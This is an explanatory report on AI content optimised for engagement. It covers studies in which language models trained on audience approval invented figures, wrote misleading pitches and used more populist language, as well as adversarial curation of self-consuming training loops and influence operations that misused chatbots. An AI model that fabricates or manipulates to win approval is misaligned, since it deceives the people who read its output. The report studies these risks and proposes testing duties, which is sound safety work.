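| Qwen, winners only | 55.4% | 1.66% | 3.97% |
| Qwen, with text feedback | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
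| Llama, winners only | 52.8% | 7.78% | 6.64% |
| Llama, with text feedback | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

El and Zou's summary highlights the second row, reporting a 7.5% gain in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The disinformation percentage is correct, but the rise was from about 17 of Qwen's posts in 1,024 to about 49. Even after training, Qwen's posts contained disinformation less often than Llama's did before or after training. Disinformation became rarer in Llama's posts as they became more popular.

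"Disinformation" also has a narrow meaning in this experiment. GPT-4o checked each post for numbers or other quantitative claims that were not in the article. In one case, the article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, and the post said 80. This check would miss an invented story that contained no figures, and it would flag a true figure that was not in the article. Human reviewers agreed with GPT-4o on 18 of 20 posts, but 20 posts are too few to measure its error rate. Because GPT-4o flagged fewer than one post in twelve, wrongly passing or flagging even a few posts in a hundred could produce errors as large as the effect.

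The simulated audience is another weakness. Its members included Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and the washed-up actor from *Galaxy Quest*. They saw only the two posts, not the article, so they could not tell that a figure was invented. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and may punish fabrication.

They also repeated the experiments with simulated readers described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Qwen's disinformation rate rose from 2.70% to 4.79% with text feedback but fell slightly with training on winning posts alone, and Llama's fell with both methods. Across the two audiences, all eight trained models wrote posts that were more popular, but only three invented more numbers.

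The second set of experiments also indicates how noisy the rates are. Before any training, Qwen scored 1.66% in one set and 2.70% in the other, and Llama scored 7.78% and 5.86%. The audience could not have influenced an untrained model, so differences of one or two percentage points can arise without training. Qwen's three-point rise in the headline result is probably real, but the smaller changes may not be.

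The evidence is more consistent for sales and elections. Misleading pitches became more common in all eight sales cases, as did populist language in all eight election cases. Misleading pitches remained rare, rising from 2.28% to 2.60% for Llama with text feedback and the first audience. Populist language was already common, and rose from 26.7% to about 30% of Qwen's statements. El and Zou count phrases such as "take back" and "the system is broken" as populist, which a candidate can use without saying anything false.

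Some of the paired figures in the paper's summary come from different models or training methods. The summary pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but misleading pitches rose only 5.7% for the version of Llama that gained 6.3 points. It also pairs Llama's 4.9% gain in votes with Qwen's 22.3% rise in election disinformation. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but barely more popular.

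El and Zou tested one result on real people. Thirty-eight participants compared sales pitches for 49 products, and in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%) they preferred the pitch from the trained Llama model. This is close to the 55.9% from simulated customers. The result suggests that the gain in persuasiveness carries over to people, but the experiment didn't test whether people also reward the false claims.

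Training a model for popularity need not make it less honest if the reward also accounts for how the model persuades. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) found that rewarding a model only for changing people's beliefs substantially increased misaligned behaviour, because the reward favoured whatever changed beliefs most, honest or not. Some of the models' fabrications were deceptive and others were ordinary errors. But combining guidance on acceptable strategies, a better starting model and a reward that penalised misconduct could make models both more honest and more persuasive.

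### Training on real clicks and conversations

Meta has trained a model on the reactions of real audiences. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a model that suggests variations on an advertiser's text. The advertiser can use, edit or ignore the suggestions and run up to five versions of an ad.

Jiang and colleagues built the reward from old ads that advertisers had run in several versions, with the same picture and target audience but different text. In each pair, they marked the text with the higher click-through rate, the share of views that led to a click, as the better one. They trained a reward model to predict these results so that it could score new text automatically. Then they used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces text, receives a score and adjusts to score higher next time.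 They had to penalise length because the model tended to write ads that were too long, and they added another penalty to keep it from moving too far from its original behaviour.

For ten weeks in early 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or an earlier model that imitated well-written ads. Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click-through rate. If the models were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 3% of the time. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more ad variations, which suggests that they liked the model's output.

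The test mainly measured clicks, views and numbers of ads, which do not show whether the ads became more misleading. Advertisers want purchases more than clicks, and Jiang and colleagues would have preferred to use purchases, but these were too rare to give a clear signal. An exaggerated ad can attract clicks from people who leave as soon as they see the product, so a reward based on purchases might discourage some exaggeration. But it would not discourage false claims that buyers believe, such as those in the AI-generated supplement videos on TikTok.

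Meta has also tuned chatbots for engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Seven of the eight versions released to the public increased engagement in week-long tests. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth of engagement and 19.4% in depth.

The main reward in this training came from trained annotators who compared replies, because reactions from ordinary users were too noisy. The developers tried predicting reactions such as whether a user would send a love or thumbs-down emoji. They kept only two predictions, whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes and whether they would give a thumbs up, and used them to select training examples. They also limited each character to 3% of the training conversations, which stopped a few popular characters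 from dominating the next model.

Over the same period, the model became better at staying in character, with violations of its instructions falling from 26.6% to 5.8%. So engagement and at least one kind of quality can improve together. Week-long tests cannot show whether users are better off after months of talking to a more engaging character.

Other developers could do something similar with public data. *KARMA* (2026) describes training a reward model to predict engagement with social media comments, then using it to help train a language model. The paper notes that engagement may reflect the biases of a particular platform or group of users.

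### When popular outputs enter the next training set

In a self-consuming loop, developers train a model on data that includes the outputs of earlier models. If they reuse these outputs indiscriminately, quality and variety can decline with each generation of models, a decline that researchers call model collapse. But people rarely publish everything a model gives them. The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each prompt, and the user can request a larger version of a favourite. The public dataset JourneyDB collects only the pictures that users enlarged.

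In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) worked out what this kind of selection does over many generations. In their model, a user sees K outputs and picks one. Each output has a reward, *r*, which measures how appealing it is. The chance of picking an output is e^*r* for that output divided by the sum of e^*r* for all K outputs.

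The developer then trains the next model on a mixture. A fraction η (eta) consists of selected outputs, and the remaining 1 − η is reference data, usually real pictures or text. If the new model reproduces the mixture perfectly, each kind of output will be as common in what it generates as in its training data. This gives the update rule:

new share = (1 − η) × reference share + η × selected share

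Suppose that one kind of output makes up 1% of the real data and that selection multiplies its odds by 5. If its current share of the model's output is *s*, its selected share is 5*s* / (1 + 4*s*), by the same formula as for producers who copy what spreads. But now there is real data to dilute the effect. The kind's share stops changing when

*s* = (1 − η) × 0.01 + η × 5*s* / (1 + 4*s*)

With η = 0.1, this simplifies to 4*s*² + 0.464*s* − 0.009 = 0, and the positive solution is 0.017, or 1.7%. The table gives the result for other mixtures.

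| Selected outputs as a share of training data (η) | Final share of the kind |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.7% |
| 20% | 4.9% |
| 30% | 14% |
| 50% | 38% |
| 90% | 88% |
| 100% | 100% |

When selected outputs make up half of the training data, this kind of output grows from 1% to 2.9%, 7%, 14%, 23% and 31% over five generations, then levels off near 38%. When they make up a tenth of the data, it never reaches 2%.

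The difference arises because, while the kind is rare, each generation passes on about 5η times the kind's current share. If 5η is below 1, meaning η is below 20%, the real data keeps the kind slightly above its natural level, and without that data it would die out. If 5η is above 1, the kind can sustain its own growth until it is common. Real data also caps the kind's share of output. With η at 10%, even a kind that won every selection could not exceed 10.9% of output, because the other 90% of the training data would still contain it at its natural rate.

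Choosing from only a few outputs weakens the effect. Suppose a user sees four pictures, one of a rare kind that is five times as appealing as each of the others. The user will pick it 5/8 of the time, compared with 1/4 if all four were equally appealing, so that kind's share grows by a factor of 2.5 rather than five. When users choose from K outputs, no kind's share can grow by more than a factor of K in one round. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the model's output stays within a fixed distance of the reference data if η is below 1/K, or 25% for a choice of four.

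They prove that if training uses no real data, the average reward rises to the highest level the first model could produce, and all differences in reward disappear. When K is very large, this has the same effect as deliberately tuning the model on human preferences, with less restraint in each generation. A company could therefore train its model to please an audience without deciding to.

Training a model on audience choices rewards whatever people select for. If they pick the best-drawn of four pictures, the model gets better at drawing, but if the data comes from posts that did well in a feed, training favours whatever engages people.

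Ferbach and colleagues illustrated the theory with CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, such as airplanes and cats. In each round they generated 50,000 pictures, kept 2,500 and retrained the model on them. When they kept pictures that a classifier recognised as airplanes, the model ended up producing almost nothing else. In another test, they kept pictures that the classifier was confident about, whatever the class. The classes still became increasingly unequal, because some were easier to recognise. When two-thirds of the training data was real, the classes stayed roughly equal and the average reward still improved.

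### Saboteurs, other models and changing tastes

Later studies relaxed the assumptions that selectors are honest, that a model learns only from its own outputs, and that people's tastes stay the same.

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, Wei and Zhang (2025) consider a company that pays people to pick bad outputs on a competitor's platform. The competitor's model still learns what users like if the saboteurs' choices are positively correlated with those of genuine users. This is no longer guaranteed if the correlation is negative, and adding real data isn't enough to defend against the attack. Bots that promote posts in a feed could have a similar effect if those posts later become training data.

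For example, suppose genuine users cut the odds of one kind of output to a fifth, but 5% of selectors are saboteurs who multiply its odds by 50. In a loop with no real data and a large K, that kind would disappear without the saboteurs, but with them it levels off at about 4% of output. A small group can therefore keep unwanted material in circulation, though in this case it cannot make it dominant.

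Models can also pick up the preferences of one another's audiences. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, studied two models that train on each other's outputs as well as their own. With enough real data, both models still stabilize, but training a model on more human-selected data can make it less aligned with its own users.

In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained two image models, one with a selection rule that preferred warm colours and the other with a rule that preferred cool ones. Half of each model's training data was real. In each round, they added 2,000 selected pictures to the 8,000 that the warm model trained on. This raised the model's score for warm colours when no more than 30% of its synthetic pictures came from the cool model, but lowered the score when more did. A developer who selects synthetic data from the open web may face this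 problem, since much of that data will come from other companies' models and reflect the tastes of those companies' users.

People's tastes may also shift towards what they see. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) model this in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* by moving users' preferences a little towards the average output after each round. If the model trains only on selected outputs, a kind of output with a large enough early lead takes over, and users come to prefer it. With enough real data in training, the loop always reaches the same mix of outputs, wherever it started.

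Their experiment with CIFAR-10 started with simulated users who liked airplanes. Over 20 rounds without real data, airplanes rose from about 10% of the model's output to over 95%. When the users started out liking cats, cats came to dominate instead. With 90% real data, the classes stayed fairly balanced in both cases.

The experiment is more encouraging than the proof. At the preference strength used in the experiment, the proof guarantees a single outcome only if selected outputs make up less than about one ten-billionth of the training data. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their condition covers the worst case and that much larger shares can work in practice, so developers cannot use the theory to determine how much synthetic data is safe.

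All these studies assume that the same selection repeats for many rounds. The experiments used small models, and the researchers wrote most of the selection rules themselves. None shows that a commercial model has started producing more of some kind of output because that kind did well in feeds. There is better evidence that AI-generated content gets into training data. Ferbach and colleagues cite earlier work that found AI-generated images in LAION-5B, a large set of web images that developers use for training.

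### Training on popular posts

Popular posts written by people can also make poor training data. For *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained language models on tweets from a public collection covering 2021 to 2023 and defined "junk" in two ways.

The first definition of junk was based on popularity and length. Junk tweets had more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes in total and were shorter than 30 tokens, the words or parts of words that a language model processes. The comparison tweets were longer than 100 tokens and had no reactions. For the second definition, GPT-4o-mini classified tweets by content and style, marking them as junk if they had a superficial topic, such as a conspiracy theory or exaggerated claim, or used attention-seeking language such as clickbait. Its labels agreed with those of three graduate students 76% of the time.

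Xing and colleagues trained four models on junk or comparison tweets, using about 1.2 million tokens of each for the popularity test. They then briefly trained every model to follow instructions, in the same way. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Test | Original model | Comparison tweets (popularity) | Junk tweets (popularity) | Comparison tweets (style) | Junk tweets (style) |
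|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, reasoning step by step | 77.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 | 76.6 | 67.7 |
| Finding information in long texts | 93.9 | 89.7 | 71.0 | 93.8 | 86.2 |
| Risk of following harmful instructions (lower is better) | 61.4 | 68.0 | 88.8 | 83.8 | 84.4 |

Training on short, popular tweets did more damage than training on tweets with a junk style. It lowered the reasoning score by 15 points compared with training on long, ignored tweets, whereas junk style lowered it by 9. The safety score got much worse, by almost the same amount, whether or not the tweets had a junk style.

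Length explains some of the damage, since a model trained on very short texts may get worse at handling long ones. Xing and colleagues also tested popularity and length separately. Popularity alone lowered the reasoning score by 16.6 points, and length alone lowered it by 10. Length had the larger effect on safety, raising the risk score by 28.6 points compared with 6.4 for popularity. Popularity was only weakly related to the quality labels, so checking it seems to catch harmful training data that a style check would miss.

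Many of the reasoning failures came from models answering without working through the problem, including 84% of the failures of the model trained on popular junk. This looks partly like a habit of giving short answers, which might be easier to fix than lost knowledge. After six rounds of revising its answers in response to criticism from GPT-4o-mini, the model skipped its reasoning about as rarely as the original model did, but criticising its own answers did not help.

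Further training repaired only part of the damage. Xing and colleagues trained the damaged model on up to 50,000 examples of how to follow instructions, ten times the usual number, and separately on up to 2.4 million tokens of ordinary web text. The best results narrowed the gap with the original model from about 20 points to 17.3 on reasoning, from about 23 to 9 on long texts, and from about 27 to 17.4 on safety. Some of the remaining gap came from training on tweets of any kind, since even the comparison tweets had lowered the reasoning score by 5 points.

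The personality results are harder to interpret because training on the comparison tweets also greatly raised the model's psychopathy score. On a questionnaire about how it would act in various situations, the original model scored 2.2. The score was 39.7 after training on comparison tweets and 75.7 after training on popular junk, but only 29.4 after training on an equal mixture of the two.

The amount of junk also matters. When short, popular tweets made up 20% of the mixture, the model did almost as well on all three tests in the table as it did with none. When junk was defined by style, replacing a fifth of it with better tweets restored the reasoning score completely. Developers don't normally finish training a model on only viral tweets, so the experiment is a reason to screen training data but doesn't show that current models are getting worse. It also tested popular posts in general,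 so it provides little evidence about the effect of popular AI-generated ones.

### What data filtering changes

Laboratories can control both routes by filtering their training data, because a post that spreads in a feed affects a model only if someone chooses to train on it. They can remove AI-generated material, which lowers η, or exclude particular kinds of material from the data they keep.

In the example above with η at 50%, selection raises a kind from 1% to 38% of output. If a filter removes 90% of that kind from the selected data, its odds halve in each round of selection instead of growing fivefold, and its final share is 0.7%. If the filter removes half, the final share is 19%. The filter has to remove more than 60% to stop the kind from sustaining its own growth. An imperfect filter can work well, but one that is slightly too weak may leave most of the problem in place.

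The choice of real data also matters. Wei and colleagues wanted to keep each of four CIFAR-10 classes, out of ten, at 8% or more of the model's output, even though the simulated users preferred airplanes. When half of the training data was real and divided equally among the classes, all four fell below 8%. Weighting the real data towards those four classes kept them all above 8%, with only a third of the training data real.

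Xing and colleagues suggest screening out short, highly popular posts. Such a filter would be easy to apply because it needs only reaction and word counts. But it would also remove good short posts, and it works only if the data still includes reaction counts, which may be missing from text copied from elsewhere on the web.

Filters also introduce biases. When Ferbach and colleagues selected pictures that a classifier was confident about, some classes gradually became rarer, although nobody had intended that. They also note that the filter behind the LAION-Aesthetics image collection was trained on ratings by people who were mostly from rich Western countries. If many laboratories use the same filter, models could learn to satisfy its makers' tastes instead of the audience's.

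Finally, a filter can remove only the faults it can detect. Clickbait phrases and strings of capital letters are easy to find, but a filter for them would miss a soberly worded report that changed a death toll from 78 to 80.

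## What are model providers responsible for?

Model providers choose their own training data, so they are plainly responsible for what a model learns from it. Their responsibility is less clear when a customer posts an output on another company's platform and that platform's ranking spreads it to millions of people, because the provider only made the output cheap to produce.

The argument that the provider still shares responsibility has three premises:

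- The provider makes bulk production cheap.
- It can foresee that some customers will post in bulk and that feeds will select whatever engages people.
- It can reduce the resulting harm at a reasonable cost.

The case for holding providers responsible rests partly on a moral assumption that someone who knowingly contributes to a harm, and could easily reduce it, ought to do so even if others contribute more. El and Zou add an economic argument that the public usually suffers the harm from deceptive ads and disinformation, while the organisations that deploy the models may answer for it only if a court finds them liable. A provider that considered only its own profits would therefore do too little to prevent that harm.

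### The provider's contribution

Low production costs make bulk posting profitable, because a few popular posts can pay for many that fail. Model providers set much of that cost. A provider that charges per clip earns as much from a failed post as from a popular one, so it has a financial interest in volume.

A company that runs a model on its own servers receives every prompt, generates every output and can close a customer's account. Camera makers also made pictures easier to make, and few people blame them for spam, but they have no further contact with a camera after selling it.

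Critics of the argument can reply that most of these outputs are harmless. In one of Mark Lawrence I Garilao's AI cartoons, which has over 2 million views according to MPR News, a kitten asks to swim in a pool of rainbow slime and finds its father stuck in it. Someone reviewing his clips one at a time would have no reason to refuse any of them. Koebler of 404 Media argues that the harm comes from the total volume, because mass-produced AI material diverts attention from artists and photographers who don't use AI. If a thousand producers each took a thousandth of those artists' audience, none would do noticeable damage, but a provider that supplied them all would have contributed to the whole loss.

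That reply depends on evidence that the combined output does harm. Measurements of human creators' losses are scarce, and many viewers like the cartoons. The reply is much stronger for fake grassroots campaigns. A hundred comments on a court case may each express a reasonable opinion, but if one operator wrote them all for a hundred invented people, readers will overestimate how many people hold that opinion. Checking the comments individually would not reveal this.

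### What the provider can foresee

OpenAI foresaw the general problem. In February 2021, it clarified that customers could not build tweet or Instagram generators, according to the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026). It also reviewed customers' applications at the time. In November 2022, three weeks before ChatGPT's release, it stopped requiring customers to register their applications and switched to monitoring for violations. The current policy does not ban tweet generators.

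Predicting which outputs will spread is much harder, and nobody could have been expected to predict that the crustacean images would. But to justify a general precaution, a provider only needs to know that customers will post many outputs and that feeds will promote a few of them for reasons unrelated to truth.

Providers can fairly object that they don't see where outputs go. The same prompt might produce a picture of an old woman's birthday cake for a family joke or for a Facebook Page with 80,000 followers. Garilao makes his characters in ChatGPT, animates them in KlingAI and finishes the clips in other software, so OpenAI sees only part of the process. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes malicious users who increasingly combine several companies' models, including one Russian operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other video generators.

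Customers often reveal what they are doing. In OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a user in Pakistan asked ChatGPT to help carry out instructions that required each fake account to post 20 times a day. Some scam workers in Cambodia asked for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts of Chinese origin that asked for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms. Investigators can also search the web for text that a suspicious account has generated. After one user generated seven tweets from a single prompt, OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account.

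Such searches usually start from a suspicion, and they work better for exact wording than for edited images. Given this objection, providers can't reasonably be required to track every output, but they could still be required to act on what customers disclose.

### What the provider can do at reasonable cost

Producers who dislike one company's restrictions can use an open-weight model, which they download and run themselves. The developer can't monitor how they use it or close their accounts. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) announced a 30-billion-parameter model that Meta released in August 2026 under the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard software licence that doesn't restrict what people use the software for. Meta also offers a much larger model, Muse Spark Open, for download. These models are meant mainly for agents and coding, but an agent can write and schedule posts.

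How much this weakens the case for restrictions depends on the price and quality of the alternatives. A producer who gets one hit per 100 clips and earns $1,000 per hit makes a profit as long as a clip costs less than $10. Suppose a provider's restrictions raise the effective cost from $7.50 to $12 because the producer keeps losing accounts and starting over. The producer gives up if the best unrestricted model costs $15 a clip, but if it costs $9, the producer switches and still makes a $100 profit per 100 clips. Restrictions can therefore deter only producers for whom switching is too expensive or gives worse results.

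A provider that knowingly helps a fraudster can't excuse itself by saying the fraudster could have found help elsewhere, just as a locksmith can't justify helping a burglar by pointing to another locksmith. But refusing does less good when help is available elsewhere. OpenAI describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the user's later status reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without it.

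Providers can make a stronger objection by pointing to platforms. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should generally place the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. For amplification, that is usually the platform. It has data on how many people saw each post, and one change to its ranking affects material from every model, as well as human-made clickbait.

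This makes the platform primarily responsible for reach, but providers can do some things more easily. X might see six seemingly unrelated accounts posting six different tweets, while OpenAI sees one customer generating them from one prompt. A provider can also spot a customer producing material for several platforms at once. Platforms also earn money from engagement, so they may not want to act even when they are best placed to. Calabresi's principle supports dividing the work according to what each company can see and change.

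Strict limits on the number of generations would also burden honest creators, and would often restrict the wrong people. With a limit of 100 generations a week, a filmmaker who needs 300 clips to get 20 for a short film would be stopped. A content farm that publishes its first attempts could still make 50 videos with 50 generations.

A detector that catches most spammers can still flag mostly honest customers, because honest customers far outnumber spammers. Suppose 1,000 of a provider's million customers are spammers, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It flags 900 spammers and 9,990 honest customers, so about 92% of the customers it flags are honest. If it wrongly flagged only one honest customer in 10,000, that number would fall from 9,990 to about 100. Until a detector is that accurate, a provider should use it to decide which accounts to examine,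 or perhaps slow down, rather than which to ban.

### Which duties survive the objections

The best-supported duty is to check what else changes when a model is trained for engagement. Providers fully control how they train their models, so they can meet this duty even though they can't see where outputs end up, and no platform could do it with less effort. The duty also doesn't restrict honest customers. Other people could still tune an open-weight model to win likes, but that wouldn't be the provider's doing.

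A provider that trains a model to win likes should measure the model's false and manipulative claims before and after the training, and should not release it if those claims have increased. This rule is more defensible than an absolute ban on such training, which would go beyond the evidence, since only one of the two models that El and Zou trained this way began inventing more figures.

A duty to test the outputs most likely to spread, as well as typical ones, is almost as well supported. Suppose a model produces a harmful falsehood once in 10,000 generations. A tester who reads 1,000 random outputs has about a 90% chance of seeing no failures. A million generations would contain about 100 failures, and those 100 might get most of the attention in a feed.

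A provider could imitate this selection before release. It could take 10,000 prompts of the kind producers use, generate 100 outputs for each, and have software pick the most engaging output in each batch. If one output in 10,000 is ordinarily a failure, about 1% of the batches will contain one. About one of the 10,000 selected outputs will then be a failure if failures are no more engaging than other outputs, and about 100 will be if a failure is always the most engaging output in its batch. The failure rate among selected outputs could therefore be up to 100 times the ordinary rate, and comparing the two rates would show whether selection makes this fault more common.

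Testers would also have less to read. If 1% of winners fail, reading 300 winners would give testers a 95% chance of finding at least one failure, whereas they would need to read about 30,000 random outputs for the same chance. They would still have to generate 30,000 outputs to get the 300 winners, which is cheap for text but expensive for video. The test also depends on how well the software predicts real engagement, and the provider would have to resist using the same software to make the model more engaging.

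Fixing the faults that testers find won't remove every dangerous output. To have a 90% chance of no failures in a million generations, a model would need a failure rate of about one in ten million. Testing is most useful for faults the user didn't request, such as an invented death toll in a news summary. It does little about pictures like Shrimp Jesus, where the model did what the user asked.

The next responsibility is marking outputs as AI-generated. A mark can stay with a file in places the provider can't monitor, and it doesn't restrict what people can generate. Marking places little burden on most honest customers, though some may lose engagement when a platform turns the mark into a visible label. How well marks survive editing and whether viewers benefit from them are separate questions.

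Providers should share signals with platforms because each company sees only part of an operation. A platform can tell a provider which accounts look suspicious, and the provider can check whether they posted its outputs. OpenAI's *Operation "Uncle Spam"* (2025) describes a Chinese network that OpenAI banned after a lead from Meta's investigators. The network generated posts on both sides of divisive American issues. Another lead from Meta exposed a Russian operation that wrote about African politics. The duty to share is strongest for coordinated deception and weaker for high volume alone, because a provider that sent platforms a list of its busiest customers would expose many honest people's private work.

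The case for enforcing spam rules is strong when the spam deceives people and weak when it is only tedious. Fake reviewers have no legitimate interest that a ban would harm, but Garilao does. Monitoring for bulk patterns across accounts is the weakest duty on its own, because volume is a poor sign of bad intent and monitoring intrudes on everyone. But providers need some monitoring to find coordinated accounts. The best signs of bad intent combine volume with something more specific, such as batches of comments in different invented voices, requests for code to run many accounts, or instructions to hide where the writer lives.

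### What the usage policies prohibit

The four large providers in the table all prohibit spam, but they differ in how much else they specify. The table covers OpenAI's policy in force since 20 November 2026, Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) and Meta's *Acceptable Use Policy* for Llama 3, an older open-weight model.

| Provider | Spam | Fake accounts and engagement | Passing AI work off as human |
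|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Banned, in a list with deceit, fraud, scams and impersonation | No specific rule beyond that list | No specific rule beyond that list |
| Anthropic | Banned | Bans invented personas, fake reviews and networks that hide a common source | Banned if it misleads people about origin or about whether they are dealing with a human |
| Google | Banned | No specific rule, but a general ban on deceptive actions | Banned if done in order to deceive |
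| Meta (Llama 3) | Banned | Bans "false online engagement", including fake reviews | Banned |

None of these policies sets a number of posts at which ordinary publishing becomes spam. A picture of Jesus made of shrimp breaks no specific rule in any of them, though posting hundreds a day might count as spam. The caption "Made it with my own hands!" would break both Google's and Meta's rules. Garilao's openly AI-generated cartoons seem acceptable under all four policies.

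If the operators of the network of fake news channels on YouTube had used Claude, Anthropic's model, Anthropic's rules would have covered much of what they did. Anthropic prohibits customers from using networks of seemingly independent outlets to hide that their material comes from one source. It also prohibits planting material that misrepresents its origin in order to influence search engines or AI systems, and evading other platforms' rules. Under the last rule, Anthropic doesn't need its own definition of spam to act against customers who evade YouTube's spam rules.

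Model providers have added further rules for agents, which can post and click as well as write. Anthropic bars customers from using agents for click farming or for fake likes and comments, and OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025) bars using its agent to spam or mislead people.

Meta's August 2026 terms made developers who build products with its newer hosted models responsible for any labels or provenance marks the law requires, according to ConductAtlas, which records changes to companies' terms. That makes sense when a developer controls the finished product, but a small app maker is less able than Meta to notice when the same operator is using several apps.

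### What the companies enforce

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for July to December 2025, or almost 8,000 a day. This total covers all violations, so it doesn't show how many accounts were banned for spam. Anthropic may also warn customers or slow their access instead of banning them immediately. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* provides for notices to users, with further consequences if they repeat the violation.

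The companies' threat reports give more detail, but they concentrate on other kinds of misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven areas, including cyberattacks, influence operations and biological misuse, but not bulk entertainment made for advertising money. Anthropic also warns that it selected the most notable and novel cases, so they are not typical.

Most of the influence operations whose reach OpenAI describes found small audiences. One operation, in which each fake account was supposed to post 20 times a day, supported Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. Its Facebook Pages typically had a few hundred followers, and a typical post drew fewer than ten reactions. A Russian operation about African politics had one Page with about 3,000 followers and three others with almost none. Both operations had more success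 placing articles on news websites than posting in feeds. Regional outlets in Argentina published some of the first operation's articles, and African sites published the second's under the name of "Dr Manuel Godsin", an academic who seems not to exist.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a similar result. ChatGPT users promoted the "International Burke Institute", a supposed expert community whose sovereignty index favoured Russia. Most of its social media posts had few views, though related Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. ChatGPT wrote the promotional posts but not the articles on the institute's website. OpenAI checked 36 of them, and 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. Banning the accounts removed a source of publicity but left the website in place.

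Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025) describes a business that promoted its clients' political views through more than 100 automated accounts, which reached tens of thousands of real accounts. The business used Claude both to set up the automated accounts and to make tactical decisions about engagement.

OpenAI traced six tweets from an operation linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network, to a single prompt. The most successful had more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, and the least successful had 57 views on an account with 827. OpenAI concludes that follower counts probably mattered more than the use of AI to write the tweets. Followers seem to explain much of the gap, but the larger account also got more views per follower, about 0.25 compared with 0.07. The tweets also differed in wording, and because a model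 wrote all six, they can't show how human-written tweets would have done.

These audiences are tiny compared with those of commercial AI slop, such as the ghost-creator network on YouTube, which has more than 45 million views. Part of the difference may be that investigators stopped the political operations early. Reporters and researchers tend to notice commercial producers that have already succeeded. But the published cases give little sign that providers pursue commercial slop with similar effort, and they would find it hard to do so under rules that don't define spam.

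### Liability in the United States

American law protects platforms more than it protects model providers, although platforms are the ones that amplify content. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information supplied by "another information content provider." If a user posts a defamatory AI-generated video, the victim can usually sue the user but not the platform.

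A model provider has a weaker claim to this protection. The statute defines an information content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, which seems to describe a company whose model composed it. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested this reading during the Supreme Court hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, and Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law, have argued that it doesn't cover generative AI. A provider could answer that the user created the content by writing the prompt and that the model was only a tool. That argument is stronger when a model corrects a user's spelling than when it makes up an accusation of a crime. As of December 2026, neither Congress nor the Supreme Court had settled the question.

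Courts also disagree about recommendations. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), a federal appeals court in New York held that Section 230 protected Facebook's recommendations of users' posts. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), an appeals court in Philadelphia treated TikTok's recommendations as the company's own speech and allowed claims over a ten-year-old girl's death to proceed. If other courts follow *Anderson*, platforms will have more reason to worry about what their feeds promote.

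Losing immunity wouldn't by itself make a provider liable. A plaintiff would still need to show that the provider broke a legal duty, and users have no general right to a feed without low-quality content. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court dismissed a radio host's claim over a false embezzlement accusation from ChatGPT, partly because the journalist who received it hadn't believed it. Claims that a provider helped someone else do wrong are also hard to win. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court held that platforms hadn't aided a terrorist attack simply by offering the attackers' organisation the same service as everyone else. A provider that treats a slop maker like any other customer could make a similar defence, though it would be weaker if the provider had received a specific warning.

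Regulators have tried to hold a tool maker responsible for bulk deception. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission accused Rytr, an AI writing service, of giving customers the means to produce fake reviews, and Rytr agreed to an order to stop offering its review generator. In December 2025, under new leadership, the commission set the order aside. The case was close to the argument that providers are responsible because their tools make deceptive content cheap to produce. Its reversal leaves American providers mostly to set their own duties on spam.

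### The division of duties in the European Union

European Union law assigns duties by role, and the Digital Services Act governs platforms. A platform risks liability for illegal posts if it knows about them and fails to act. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce systemic risks, including those their recommendation systems create for elections, public health and children. The European Commission can fine these platforms up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover.

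The AI Act governs companies that supply or use AI systems. Its transparency rules, which began to apply in August 2026, require providers, including those of open-source systems, to mark generated material in a form that software can detect. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act includes large-scale harmful manipulation among these risks, so a developer that follows it has a reason to test how its model might deceive large numbers of people.

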